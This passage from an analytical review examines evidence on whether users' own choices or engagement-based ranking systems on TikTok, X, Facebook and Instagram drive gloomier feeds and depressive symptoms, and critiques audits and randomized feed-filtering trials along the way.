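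But people may choose sad music for reasons other than wanting to feel sad. *Why Do Depressed People Prefer Sad Music?* (Yoon, Verona and colleagues, 2019) repeated the music experiment with 76 female students and asked them to explain their choices. Of the 38 depressed women, 21 chose sad music, compared with 5 of the other 38. Thirteen of those 21 said it was relaxing, calming or soothing, and only three mentioned a negative emotion.

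The depressed women also reported less sadness from their chosen clip than they had felt before the tasks. This is weaker evidence that the music helped, because the earlier rating used a different scale and came after an interview about depression.

In a further test, Yoon and colleagues played pairs of clips that differed in both emotion and energy. Depressed women chose slow, sad music over happy music more often than the other participants did, but they showed no such preference for energetic sad music. Calmness alone can't explain this, because they weren't especially drawn to calm, happy music.

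Arens and Stangier (2020), in *Sad as a Matter of Evidence*, found more support for familiarity. They studied 50 patients with depression and 50 other adults, with an average age of 41. About half of the patients chose sad music, compared with a third of the others. Patients who chose it agreed more strongly that it "made me feel like myself" than that it made them feel good, while the reverse was true of the others.

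The two explanations are compatible. Arens and Stangier didn't ask whether the chosen clip was calming, but when they asked patients about sadness in general, the patients rated it about as highly for soothing or pleasing them as for confirming who they were. A depressed person may find a slow, sad song restful partly because it matches how they already feel.

The same preference could help explain why negative, calm content on phones was associated with more depressive symptoms in Kelly and colleagues' study. Such content may even have helped people a little. A researcher could test this by asking people why they opened the content and how they felt before and after.

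### Posts that contain distorted thinking

Fewer studies examine what people choose to see on social media itself. Simply Psychology's *Social Media Content Choices & Depressive Symptoms* describes a survey of 157 Belgian adolescents. Those who said they would choose sad posts when sad had more depressive symptoms. The survey was conducted only once and measured intentions rather than actual choices.

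In *One-shot intervention reduces online engagement with distorted content*, Hasan, Epping and colleagues (2025) observed how people responded to posts in a simulated version of Twitter. They used ChatGPT to write 60 posts, which a clinical psychologist checked. Half contained cognitive distortions, which are exaggerated and unrealistically negative thoughts, such as "I'll never find love. I'm just not good enough for anyone." The rest were ordinary posts with a similar range of sentiment scores, including complaints about a new phone or bad weather. Researchers who scored only valence would therefore have rated many of the distorted and ordinary posts alike.

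The 838 participants could like or share each post, and afterward they completed the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. The researchers assigned about half of them to do this before a short lesson on recognizing distorted thinking. Among those 418 people, those with more severe symptoms tended to like distorted posts more often (correlation of 0.34) and share them more often (0.24). Participants as a whole, however, liked only 19% of distorted posts, compared with 42% of the others.

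Everyone saw posts drawn from the same set, so differences between people's feeds can't explain the result. When asked to identify distorted posts, people with more symptoms were more inclined than others to call any post distorted, so they also didn't seem to be missing the distortions. Hasan and colleagues suggest that people with more symptoms like such posts because the posts fit their own beliefs. They may also have wanted to support the imagined writer, since a like can express sympathy as well as agreement.

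The experiment doesn't rule out life events either. The PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks, so a man whose wife left him ten days ago will probably score higher than usual and may also find "I'll never find love" more convincing than he normally would. Hasan and colleagues could have checked for this by asking about recent events or repeating the test with the same people a few months later.

The lesson was under 250 words and didn't tell people to avoid distorted posts or mention any link with mental illness. Participants then practiced spotting distortions in 30 posts. People who did this training before the main task liked 14% of distorted posts and shared 5.5%, compared with 19% and 11.2% among people who had not yet done it. Responses to ordinary posts hardly differed between the groups. The reduction was similar at all levels of depressive symptoms. The researchers measured these responses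 immediately after the training and did not test whether it reduced anyone's symptoms.

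## What the ranking system adds to the user's own choices

Participants in Hasan and colleagues' simulated Twitter saw posts from a fixed set, regardless of what they liked or shared. On a real platform, their likes would have influenced which posts came next. A slight preference for gloomy posts could therefore produce a much gloomier feed, even if the preference never grew.

### How behavior becomes exposure

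Platforms have far more posts than anyone can read. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* estimates that Twitter's users wrote about 400 million posts a day while reading only a few hundred each. A typical ranking system narrows them down as follows:

1. Remove illegal material and gather a set of candidate posts, such as recent ones from accounts the user follows.
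2. Predict how likely the user is to respond to each candidate in various ways.
3. Multiply each predicted probability by a weight and add up the results to get a score.
4. Show the posts with the highest scores first, mixed with advertisements.
5. Record how the user responds and update the predictions for the next round.

In April 2023, Twitter's ranking system predicted ten kinds of response, including replying to a post and staying on it for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) report in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that X, as Twitter is now called, weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like.

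Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a photograph of a puppy and no chance of replying to it, but a 10% chance of liking a post about layoffs and a 1% chance of replying. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 27, the photograph scores 0.20 and the layoffs post scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.37. The software therefore ranks the layoffs post first without having to detect that it is sadder, even though the user is half as likely to like it.

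### A slight preference over many rounds

In a simple model with invented numbers, 20% of a woman's feed is negative. She responds to 12% of negative posts and 10% of the others. The ranking system then sets the negative share of her next feed equal to the negative share of her responses:

next share = 0.12 × p ÷ (0.12 × p + 0.10 × (1 − p))

where p is the current negative share. If she sees 1,000 posts in the first round, she responds to 24 of the 200 negative posts and 80 of the other 800, so the next feed is 24 ÷ 104, or 23%, negative.

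| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative share of feed | 20% | 23% | 26% | 30% | 34% | 38% | 61% | 91% |

Her preference and the formula stay the same in every round. Without the preference, the feed would stay at 20% negative posts. Without the updating, it would also stay at 20%, and only 23% of her responses would be to negative posts. The increase needs both, so it makes little sense to ask what fraction of the 61% in round 11 is her own doing. Researchers can instead ask how her feed would differ under another ranking system, or under the same system if she behaved differently.

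The negative share stops growing early if the platform chooses part of the feed without regard to her past behavior. If a quarter of the feed is always 20% negative, for instance because it consists of generally popular posts, the overall negative share levels off at 32%. The growth also stops if she tires of bad news. Suppose her response rate to negative posts falls by one percentage point for every ten points added to their share. When the feed is 40% negative, that rate will match her 10% response rate to other posts, and the negative share will stay at 40%. A shortage of suitable negative posts would have a similar effect.

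If she starts to skip negative posts, responding to only 8% of them from round 6 onward, their share of her feed falls from 38% to 17% in five rounds. But if the gloomier feed lowered her mood and so strengthened her preference for negative posts, their share would rise faster than in the table.

### Test accounts on TikTok

Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, tested how TikTok's feed responds to different behavior. They used software to operate 30 new accounts from January 1 to 7, 2026. On the first day, half of the accounts searched for expressions of distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the other half for help, with phrases such as "depression help". Each account watched 14 of the resulting videos for 10 to 15 seconds apiece.

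Every day, each account also scrolled through 40 videos in its "For You" feed. The accounts differed in how long they watched:

- Engaged accounts watched mental health videos for 25 seconds beyond an initial 7 and skipped the rest.
- Avoidant accounts skipped mental health videos after 7 seconds and watched the others for 25 seconds more.
- Passive accounts watched everything for 6 to 8 seconds.

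For the engaged and avoidant accounts, a language model used a screenshot of each video to classify whether it was about mental health. Two kinds of search and three viewing habits made six conditions, with five accounts in each. No account liked a video or followed anyone. The researchers collected 8,727 videos and later sorted them into potentially supportive and potentially harmful videos.

| Viewing habit | First-day search | Mental health videos | Potentially harmful videos |
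|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Distress | 45.3% | 27.2% |
| Engaged | Help | 45.4% | 17.8% |
| Passive | Distress | 20.2% | 18.9% |
| Passive | Help | 16.3% | 13.0% |
| Avoidant | Distress | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| Avoidant | Help | 10.9% | 8.8% |

Viewing habits affected the amount of mental health content much more than the searches did. All the accounts began with similar shares of it. In the engaged accounts, the share rose for several days and then levelled off, while in the others it dropped sharply on the second day and stayed low. The type of search mainly affected the mix of supportive and potentially harmful videos. Engaged accounts that had searched for help got more supportive videos, while those that had expressed distress in their searches got more potentially harmful ones.

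The "potentially harmful" category included suicide and self-harm, but its largest parts were misleading self-diagnosis and "toxic positivity", such as videos that dismiss depression with a "good vibes only" message. Because a cheerful video could count as potentially harmful and a sad one as supportive, the category does not measure how negative the content is.

The harmful shares are also rough. The software scored only 64.5% for potentially harmful videos on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 100% is perfect. The results are inconsistent too. Jamie and colleagues write that harmful videos made up comparable proportions of the mental health content under avoidance, but in the table the proportions were 39% to 60% for engaged accounts and 80% to 94% for the rest. The paper also gives a potentially harmful share of 42% for engaged accounts' feeds alone. That can't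 be right if the share of all their videos was 18% or 27%, because the feed supplied about 95% of those videos.

Jamie and colleagues conclude that a single day's search has a lasting effect on the feed, since even avoidant accounts kept getting some mental health videos. But the audit had no accounts that never searched, so we can't tell from it how much of this content a new user would get without searching. The percentages in the table also include the videos from the first day's searches, which made up nearly 5% of each account's total.

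Some of the rest may be misclassification. A person checked 100 videos and found that the software had flagged every one about mental health, but that only 63% of its flags were correct. The smallest counts that fit this result are 12 correct flags and 7 wrong ones, which would mean that the software wrongly flags about 8% of unrelated videos. Together with the search results, that error could account for nearly all of the avoidant accounts' 11% to 13%, but not for the engaged accounts' 45%.

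The audit shows what TikTok's system can do in a week with a new account that behaves very consistently. A real teenager would have months or years of viewing history, and might linger over a video about panic attacks on Monday and skip a similar one on Tuesday. Test accounts also have no moods or symptoms, so the audit can't show how anyone feels after seeing such a feed.

### Lasting preferences for bad news

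A ranking system can amplify real users' preferences over months only if those preferences are fairly stable. Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, looked for stable preferences in six months of records from about 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews. The records include the stories each user opened and all the stories in their feed. Researchers need both to identify a preference. For example, a user who opens equal numbers of negative and other stories prefers negative news if it made up only a fifth of the feed, but not if it made up half.

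Noh and Soroka found lasting differences in how strongly people favored negative stories, and the personalized feeds differed between people in the same way. This suggests that the preference is partly a stable trait and that personalization carries it into what people see next. Noh and Soroka also cite earlier work in which people's choices between positive and negative headlines correlated with their choices three years later. They expected people to have temporary inclinations as well as lasting tendencies, and neither finding means that the preference is fixed.

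The feed may help keep the preference stable. A user who gets mostly bad news might come to find it normal, or might follow one grim story for weeks because updates keep appearing. The study also looked at a news app and did not measure mood or depressive symptoms. Its findings make a lasting loop plausible, but someone who steadily reads about wars is not necessarily depressed.

### The same users under two rankings

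Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological one for the same people. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts the engagement-based system would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order, judging how angry, sad, anxious and happy each post's author was and how the post made them feel.

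Posts in the engagement-based feed expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), anxiety (0.23) and sadness (0.22) than posts in the chronological feed. Readers felt more anger (0.27), anxiety (0.12) and sadness (0.09), but also more happiness (0.12). Ranking by engagement therefore made the feed more emotional, but its effects on readers' emotions were not all negative. For political posts, the main difference was in anger, which was 0.75 standard deviations higher in the posts and 0.37 higher in readers.

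Twitter's ranking increased angry content the most. Anger is negative and stirring, but the screen content with the clearest link to depressive symptoms, reported by Kelly and colleagues, was negative and calm. The ranking had a small effect on readers' sadness, and the Twitter study measured reactions to single posts, not mood at the end of the day or symptoms weeks later.

Participants also said whether they wanted to see posts like each one. They rated the engagement-based posts slightly higher overall (0.06 standard deviations) but rated the political posts among them lower (−0.18). When Milli and colleagues built a feed from each person's ten most wanted posts out of the roughly twenty available, that feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the engagement-based one. A user's "own choices" can therefore mean either the posts he engages with or the posts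 he says he wants. A man may spend two minutes on an enraging post and still say he would rather not see such posts.

The chronological feed only approximates what people would see without the ranking system. As Milli and colleagues point out, people often follow accounts they first found in a ranked feed, so earlier rankings had already influenced the chronological one. Users may also write angrier posts because those get more attention. Both effects would make the comparison understate the system's total influence. The study compared feeds at one point in time, so it can't show whether the differences grew.

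Epstein and colleagues examined how X's system chose among posts from accounts people already followed. They asked 715 American users about their values and used software to detect values such as caring and tradition in the posts. The values in posts from followed accounts tended to match the user's own (average rank correlation 0.30), but the values the ranking promoted tended not to (−0.15). People may reply to posts they object to and be shown more of them as a result. Epstein and colleagues call this a possible runaway feedback loop but have not tested it causally. They also measured values rather than emotion.

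### Depressive symptoms and personal recommendations

Leung and colleagues studied recommended videos and depressive symptoms in 60 psychology students, who were mostly women and aged 20 on average (*Neural emotional processing of personally recommended short-video content and depressive symptoms*, *Computers in Human Behavior*, June 2026). The students watched two sets of short videos, one from their own TikTok or Instagram account and one from new accounts with no viewing history. epocrates' *Content, not screen time, tied to depression* (2026) describes the study.

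About a fifth of the students' recommended videos were about friendships or romantic relationships. Students with more depressive symptoms had fewer positive relationship videos in their feeds, and more negative and neutral ones. These associations remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and total screen time. They may be based on small numbers of videos, since fifty recommendations would include only about ten relationship videos.

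Electrodes on the scalp recorded frontal alpha asymmetry while the students watched. Alpha waves usually weaken when a brain region becomes more active, so comparing their strength on the left and right gives a rough measure of which side is more active. Researchers interpret relatively greater activity on the right as a sign of more negative emotional processing. Students with more symptoms showed this pattern while watching their own recommendations but not while watching the generic videos. The pattern was also stronger in students whose feeds had fewer positive relationship videos.

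On average, personalized recommendations did not produce a more negative brain response than generic ones, and students liked them better. A depressed student may find videos about her own interests more affecting, whether they are positive or negative. Or her recommendations may be gloomier because she has just been through a breakup and watches videos about breakups to the end.

The study measured feeds and symptoms only once, so it can't show which came first. It also can't isolate the ranking system's contribution, because the differences between the students' own feeds and the generic ones reflect both what the students had followed, watched and skipped and how the platforms had responded. The research team is now recruiting 13- to 16-year-olds for a possible long-term study, which could at least show whether a gloomier feed precedes a rise in symptoms.

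### Teenagers who felt bad about their bodies

In a larger study, Meta's researchers compared the feeds of teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram with the feeds of those who did not. Reuters revealed the internal document describing the study in *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025). According to Deccan Chronicle's fuller version of the story, Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–2024 school year and manually sampled the content they saw over three months.

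| Content | 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies | Other teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Related to eating disorders or focused on bodies | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| Mature themes, risky behavior, cruelty and suffering | 27% | 13.6% |

The first category included posts that prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, judged people's body types or concerned disordered eating. Instagram did not ban such posts, and Meta's existing screening tools, built to catch rule violations, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers.

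Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish the direction of cause and effect, and that unhappy teenagers might be seeking out the material. In the survey, teenagers reported whether they felt bad about their bodies *after using Instagram*, so a girl who disliked her body but saw only football clips might well have answered no. This wording also partly sorted teenagers by what they had seen, so the groups would differ somewhat even if the ranking system ignored their insecurities.

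Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the document for Reuters, said it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. The figures are consistent with that, but they cover everything the teenagers saw, which could include posts from accounts they chose to follow. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and building safer platforms. He added that Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content shown to teenagers since July 2025 and would try to limit teenagers to material in line with PG-13 films.

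A study of donated TikTok data came closer to separating users' behavior from the system's response. *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a review, describes Griffiths and colleagues' analysis of more than a million videos. Users with eating disorders got disproportionately more videos about appearance, dieting and exercise, and more that promoted eating disorders, independently of which videos they had liked. But likes are only a small part of behavior. Jamie and colleagues' test accounts never liked anything, and their feeds still diverged within days because they watched some videos for longer. Users with eating disorders may also have shaped their feeds by watching some videos for longer.

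The same problem affects surveys that ask whether people went looking for distressing posts. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Feed recommendations are the most common way teens encounter self-harm content* that about a third of secondary school pupils in England had seen self-harm material online in the previous month, mostly in their feeds and without searching for it. Some of them may have lingered over related videos without meaning to ask for more. The 27 British teenagers interviewed for *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* felt they had little control over their feeds, although they knew well how recommendations worked.

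### The missing link to later symptoms

None of these studies shows how much the ranking system and the user's own choices each contribute to predicting later depressive symptoms. The audit and the Twitter comparison isolate one influence on the feed but have no symptom scores. The students' feeds and Meta's comparison reflect both influences, and neither shows whether symptoms later changed.

A study could collect a ranked feed and a chronological one for the same person every fortnight, along with a symptom questionnaire. If a man's ranked feed were 40% negative and his chronological feed 25%, the gap of 15 percentage points would roughly measure what the current ranking added. The researchers could test whether his symptoms rose after the gap was wider than usual. But the gap would still depend partly on his earlier behavior. If a bad week made him linger over sad posts, the gap would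 widen, and the bad week might also lead to more symptoms later, whatever he saw. To avoid this problem, the researchers would need a change in the ranking that was unrelated to his mood.

Following people from their first day on a platform would also help. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* suggests collecting data from new TikTok users to see how the system responds as their habits develop. Researchers could then see each user's feed before it adapted to them, and measure their symptoms before they watched their first video.

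Georgia Tech's *New Study Could Show How TikTok's Algorithm Affects Youth Mental Health* describes a project in which Munmun De Choudhury, Amy Orben and Homa Hosseinmardi plan to analyze TikTok archives, including watch histories, donated by more than 10,000 young people in the UK. They will also simulate feeds, building on earlier research in which automated accounts either followed or ignored YouTube's recommendations. Comparing the donated histories with the simulated feeds could show how much a teenager's feed differs from one produced by fixed viewing habits. To link that difference to later symptoms, the team would need to survey the same teenagers several times.

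## Experiments that change what people see

When researchers randomly choose whose feeds will have angry posts hidden, the choice doesn't depend on anyone's mood or recent troubles. If one group later feels worse than the other by more than chance would explain, the cause must be hiding the posts or something that resulted from it, such as less time on the app.

Researchers compare everyone in the groups to which they were randomly assigned, including volunteers who hardly opened the app. People who feel low may abandon an altered feed, and leaving them out would bring back the link between mood and content that random assignment removed. This comparison gives an intention-to-treat estimate, which is usually smaller than the effect on someone who used the altered feed for hours a day.

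The webpages Kelly and Sharot assigned took only minutes to read, whereas other researchers have altered people's own feeds for a week or more. Experiments in which people quit a platform also last for weeks, but quitting changes many things besides content, such as how people spend their evenings and which friends they hear from.

### Facebook's experiment with emotional words

In January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people for a week without telling them. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. One group saw fewer of their friends' negative posts and another saw fewer positive ones. Each time the feed loaded, a post of the targeted kind had a 10%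 to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds left out posts at random.

The researchers then counted emotional words in the users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, and people who saw fewer negative posts used about seven fewer negative words per ten thousand. For someone who posts 50 words a day, the first difference amounts to about one positive word every 20 days. Each difference is about 0.02 standard deviations. With some 310,000 people in each comparison, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.013 to 0.027, so the effect is almost certainly real but tiny.

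Critics doubted that the words people post reveal how they feel. A word list counts "not happy" as positive. A woman whose feed is full of bad news may also avoid posting about her promotion out of tact, even though she is just as pleased about it. The experiment did not include a mood rating or symptom questionnaire that could settle the matter.

The objections over consent were louder. The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent, although users could not decline this experiment. The journal, *PNAS*, later published an expression of concern that Facebook's data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

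### Rain in another city

In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) used rainfall as a natural experiment, comparing it in large American cities with the emotional words in millions of Facebook users' posts. Rain increased negative posts by a little over 1% and reduced positive posts by about as much. When it rained on users, their friends in cities where it was dry also posted more negatively. The researchers estimated that each extra negative post led to 1.29 more among the writer's friends, and each extra positive post to 1.75 more. These totals add up very small effects on many friends, so they don't contradict the tiny effect that Kramer and colleagues found for each user.

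Nobody's depression makes it rain, which rules out reverse causation. But the method also assumes that rain in New York affects a friend in dry Los Angeles only through Facebook posts. The estimate is a ratio:

effect per post = extra negative posts by friends elsewhere ÷ extra negative posts in the rainy city

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wet day leads to 1,000 extra negative posts in New York and 700 by friends elsewhere. The method would give an effect of 0.7. If 300 of those 700 were caused by gloomy phone calls and canceled visits, the true effect of the posts would be 0.4.

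Coviello and colleagues left out posts about the weather, as well as friends in cities where it was also raining. This prevents some false results, such as two friends complaining about the same storm, but it can't rule out moods spreading through phone calls. The assumption that moods spread only through posts seems doubtful for close friends, who are likely to talk in other ways and whose moods probably matter most to each other.

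### Hostile politics on X

Outside researchers can now alter feeds without a platform's help by asking volunteers to install a browser extension. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024 for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, published in *Science* in 2025. A language model scored political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and flagged posts that had at least four.

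The volunteers saw their normal feeds for three days before a week of treatment. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the treatment group's feeds, which cut exposure to those posts by 91% compared with a control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added flagged posts that suited the user's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. In short surveys within the feed, people rated how angry or sad they felt on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the differences from the control groups, with 95% confidence intervals.

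| Feeling while scrolling | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | 5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sad | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | 4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

Oddly, the two treatments had effects of almost the same size. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of which would normally have been flagged. A 91% cut removes about 15 of these, while a 23% increase adds only about four.

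The position of the surveys probably explains the match. When the extension added a hostile post, it put the survey in the next free position below. In the other experiment, the control group saw the survey just after a hostile post, while the treatment group saw it in the same place with the post removed. Both experiments therefore largely compared people who had just seen a hostile post with people who had not. The results are good evidence that such a post briefly makes people angrier and sadder, but they provide little evidence of how the effects of a week of such posts add up.

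After the experiment, participants reported in a survey how often they had felt these emotions while reading social media over the past week. Their answers showed no significant effects, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the changes were probably short-lived. The study did not measure depressive symptoms.

### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether changes to a feed affect well-being over months. They analyzed 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. An extension left the feeds of some in their normal order and gave each of the others one of five new rankings:

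- One moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Another did the same and also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties.
- The last added news from reliable outlets, up to 15% of the feed.

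The researchers mainly aimed to reduce hostility between the parties, which fell slightly. They measured well-being with the WHO-5, a questionnaire about how often people have felt, for example, cheerful, calm or rested in the past two weeks. The average effect of the five rankings on WHO-5 scores was −0.003 standard deviations (standard error 0.019). The 95% confidence interval, about −0.04 to 0.03, excludes all but very small average effects.

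The trial ran for six months, but the last questionnaire went out in January 2025, about four months after the first rankings began and about three months after the others. Only 3,739 people answered it. Participants also answered a question within the feed about whether reading the platform that day had made them "angry, sad, or disgusted". The estimated effect on their answers was also close to zero, but the interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.54, which is too wide to confirm or contradict the reactions that Piccardi and colleagues found.

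According to the paper's abstract, the new rankings increased reports of negative experiences on social media. This claim is based on a fall of 0.038 standard deviations (0.014 to 0.062) in an index that combines good and bad experiences. Two of its four questions ask about meaningful connections and learning something useful, and the other two ask about things that affected the person negatively or seemed bad for the world. The fall could therefore mean that people had more bad experiences, fewer good ones or both. Stray and colleagues had planned to analyze meaningful connections separately, which would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

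The rankings that added news and posts challenging stereotypes produced most of the fall. Both brought in posts from accounts that people did not follow. The ranking that moved insults and outrage down had no significant effect on the index.

### Filtering toxic posts

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, a working paper published by the University of Warwick in July 2026, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues found that hiding toxic posts made symptoms of depression and anxiety worse. They had expected that hiding them could either help or harm people.

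Their browser extension worked on Facebook, X and Reddit. It sent the text of each post and comment to Perspective, a Google tool that predicts what share of readers would call the text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to drive someone out of a conversation. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.33, and the posts below moved up to fill the gap. For half of the treatment group, it also hid posts that portrayed opponents as inferior or as outsiders, which made little difference to the total amount hidden.

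One of the two control groups kept its normal feed, and the other lost posts and comments at random, at a rate close to the treatment group's. The second group shows whether people react to losing posts of any kind.

The researchers ran the trial during the 2024 election campaign and again in the summer of 2025. They enrolled 1,394 people, of whom 664 used the extension and completed a survey six weeks later. People dropped out of the treatment and control groups at similar rates. Toxic material made up 7.75% of what the control groups saw and 0.05% of what the treatment group saw, so the filter removed almost all of it.

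Participants answered two questionnaires before and after the treatment, each about the previous two weeks. The PHQ-8 is the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire without the question on suicidal thoughts, and the GAD-7 has seven questions on anxiety. The table shows how much more the treatment group's scores changed than the control groups'.

| Outcome after six weeks | Effect of filtering | 95% confidence interval |
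|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms (PHQ-8, 0 to 24) | 0.88 points | 0.28 to 1.49 |
| Anxiety (GAD-7, 0 to 21) | 0.74 points | 0.19 to 1.30 |
| Both combined | 0.15 SD | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| Loneliness | 0.34 SD | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| Anger | −0.03 SD | −0.29 to 0.23 |

A rise of 0.88 points on the PHQ-8 is about equivalent to nearly everyone reporting one symptom as one step more frequent. Trouble sleeping, low mood and feeling like a failure rose the most. Twelve weeks after the start, the combined score was still 0.13 standard deviations higher in the treatment group, though this estimate is less precise.

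Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also report that the share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either questionnaire rose by 12.1 percentage points. This figure is less solid because the researchers scaled PHQ-8 scores up to match the longer PHQ-9, which in effect lowered the PHQ-8 cutoff from 10 points to 9. With a PHQ-8 cutoff of 10, the share above it rose by 6.8 percentage points, and the confidence interval just includes zero. Both cutoffs are for screening and do not diagnose depression.

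### How far to trust the result

Several checks support the finding. The effect was similar in both runs of the trial, and people in the treatment group were no more likely than others to say that their experience of social media had changed. Removing posts at random did not worsen symptoms. The researchers departed from their registered plan in how they built the combined score and in their statistical model, but the planned analysis also shows an increase. Its estimated effect on depressive symptoms is smaller, at 0.59 points (0.03 to 1.14).

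The estimated effect of filtering also depends on the comparison group. People who had posts hidden at random ended up 0.08 standard deviations *better* than people with normal feeds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The main analysis combines these two control groups, as the researchers had planned, so the control average is about 0.04 lower than that of the normal-feed group alone. Compared only with normal feeds, the effect of filtering would be roughly 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11. With about half as many controls, that estimate might not be statistically significant. The robustness checks include a comparison with random hiding alone, which gives 0.20, but not one with normal feeds alone.

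The trial also enrolled little more than half of its target of about 2,578 people. Small trials tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. With a standard error of 0.05, an estimate has to reach about 0.10 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05, about one such trial in six would find a significant increase, and those trials would all overstate the effect at least twofold.

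It is also hard to believe that hiding one item in 13 on a computer had such a large effect. By the researchers' own comparison, the harm is about half as large as the benefit that distressed Mexican women got from six months' access to a therapy app.

### Hostility and company

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter made people lonelier. A man who sees his cousin swearing about the local council learns what his cousin cares about and that other people are angry too. If the filter hides the post, he is spared some rudeness but also loses a sign that people he knows are around and talking. Over six weeks, he might start to feel left out without knowing why.

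The rise in loneliness supports this idea, but the evidence for that rise is weaker than the evidence that symptoms got worse. The researchers added the loneliness questions only after the first run had shown symptoms getting worse, so the six-week estimate comes from 171 people in the second run. They meant to use a standard three-question scale but left out one question by mistake. People from the first run answered the questions once, at twelve weeks, and the filtered group was hardly lonelier than the others (0.07 standard deviations, −0.16 to 0.30). The combined estimate from both runs is 0.21 standard deviations.

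Loneliness could also result from the symptoms. The researchers measured both in the same survey, and people who become depressed often feel cut off from others. To find out which came first, they would need to ask about loneliness every few days after switching on the filter.

The effect was 0.17 standard deviations for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 for those who mainly used X, but only 0.01 for those who mainly used Reddit, where people mostly talk to strangers about a shared interest. It was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary individuals and fewer from pages and public figures. This is what the company argument predicts. But the researchers could not see who was friends with whom, so they classed an author as a likely peer if the account was unverified, got few likes and appeared in only one participant's feed. Many strangers also fit that description.

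The effect was also larger for Democrats and Republicans than for independents. Most of the hidden political posts with a clear side came from the user's own side, so the filter may have hidden posts by people's political allies. On Facebook, however, only about 9% of toxic posts were political, so politics does not explain most of what the filter hid there.

Another possible explanation is that people spent more time on other sites. In an earlier experiment with a similar filter, participants spent about 2.4 more minutes a day on a group of less toxic sites, which included Instagram and TikTok. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues find this reassuring because time on more toxic sites did not increase. But a site with little toxic content can still make people feel bad about their looks or social lives. Two or three minutes a day is probably too little to explain the whole effect, though nobody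 has tested this.

### What a null result rules out

Stray and colleagues tested a ranking that moved toxic posts down and found no effect on well-being (0.003 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval about −0.05 to 0.06). A fall in well-being as large as the rise in symptoms in the Warwick trial would be far outside that interval. The two trials shared several researchers and covered the same platforms, so their conflicting results need explaining.

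The treatments differed in strength. The Warwick extension hid toxic posts completely, while the ranking only moved them down within a batch, where someone who kept scrolling would still find them. The outcome measures also differed. The WHO-5 measures good feelings and could miss a rise in worry or sleeplessness. Alternatively, the Warwick result could be largely due to chance.

Limited use of the altered feeds is another likely reason for the null result. Participants in the ranking trial spent only about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser where the extension worked. More than half said they used social media for over 90 minutes a day, mostly out of the extension's reach. If effects are proportional to the share of viewing that changes, then

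measured effect = effect of changing everything × share of viewing changed

For someone who uses social media for 90 minutes a day, the extension altered about 9% of that time. If changing all of it shifted well-being by 0.4 standard deviations, the trial would measure a shift of only 0.04, at the edge of its confidence interval. The trial therefore rules out a noticeable average benefit or harm from these rankings at the exposure participants had, but the same rankings could still have a sizeable effect if applied on every device. The 9% is a rough estimate because self-reported hours are unreliable.

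People can also compensate for a changed feed by switching to other platforms or devices. In the ranking trial, time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on X rose by 0.32. The extension could not record what people did on their phones, where they might have seen the insults it had moved down on their computers. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only in a browser, which reduces this problem if people comply. In the Warwick trial, participants reported no shift from computers to phones.

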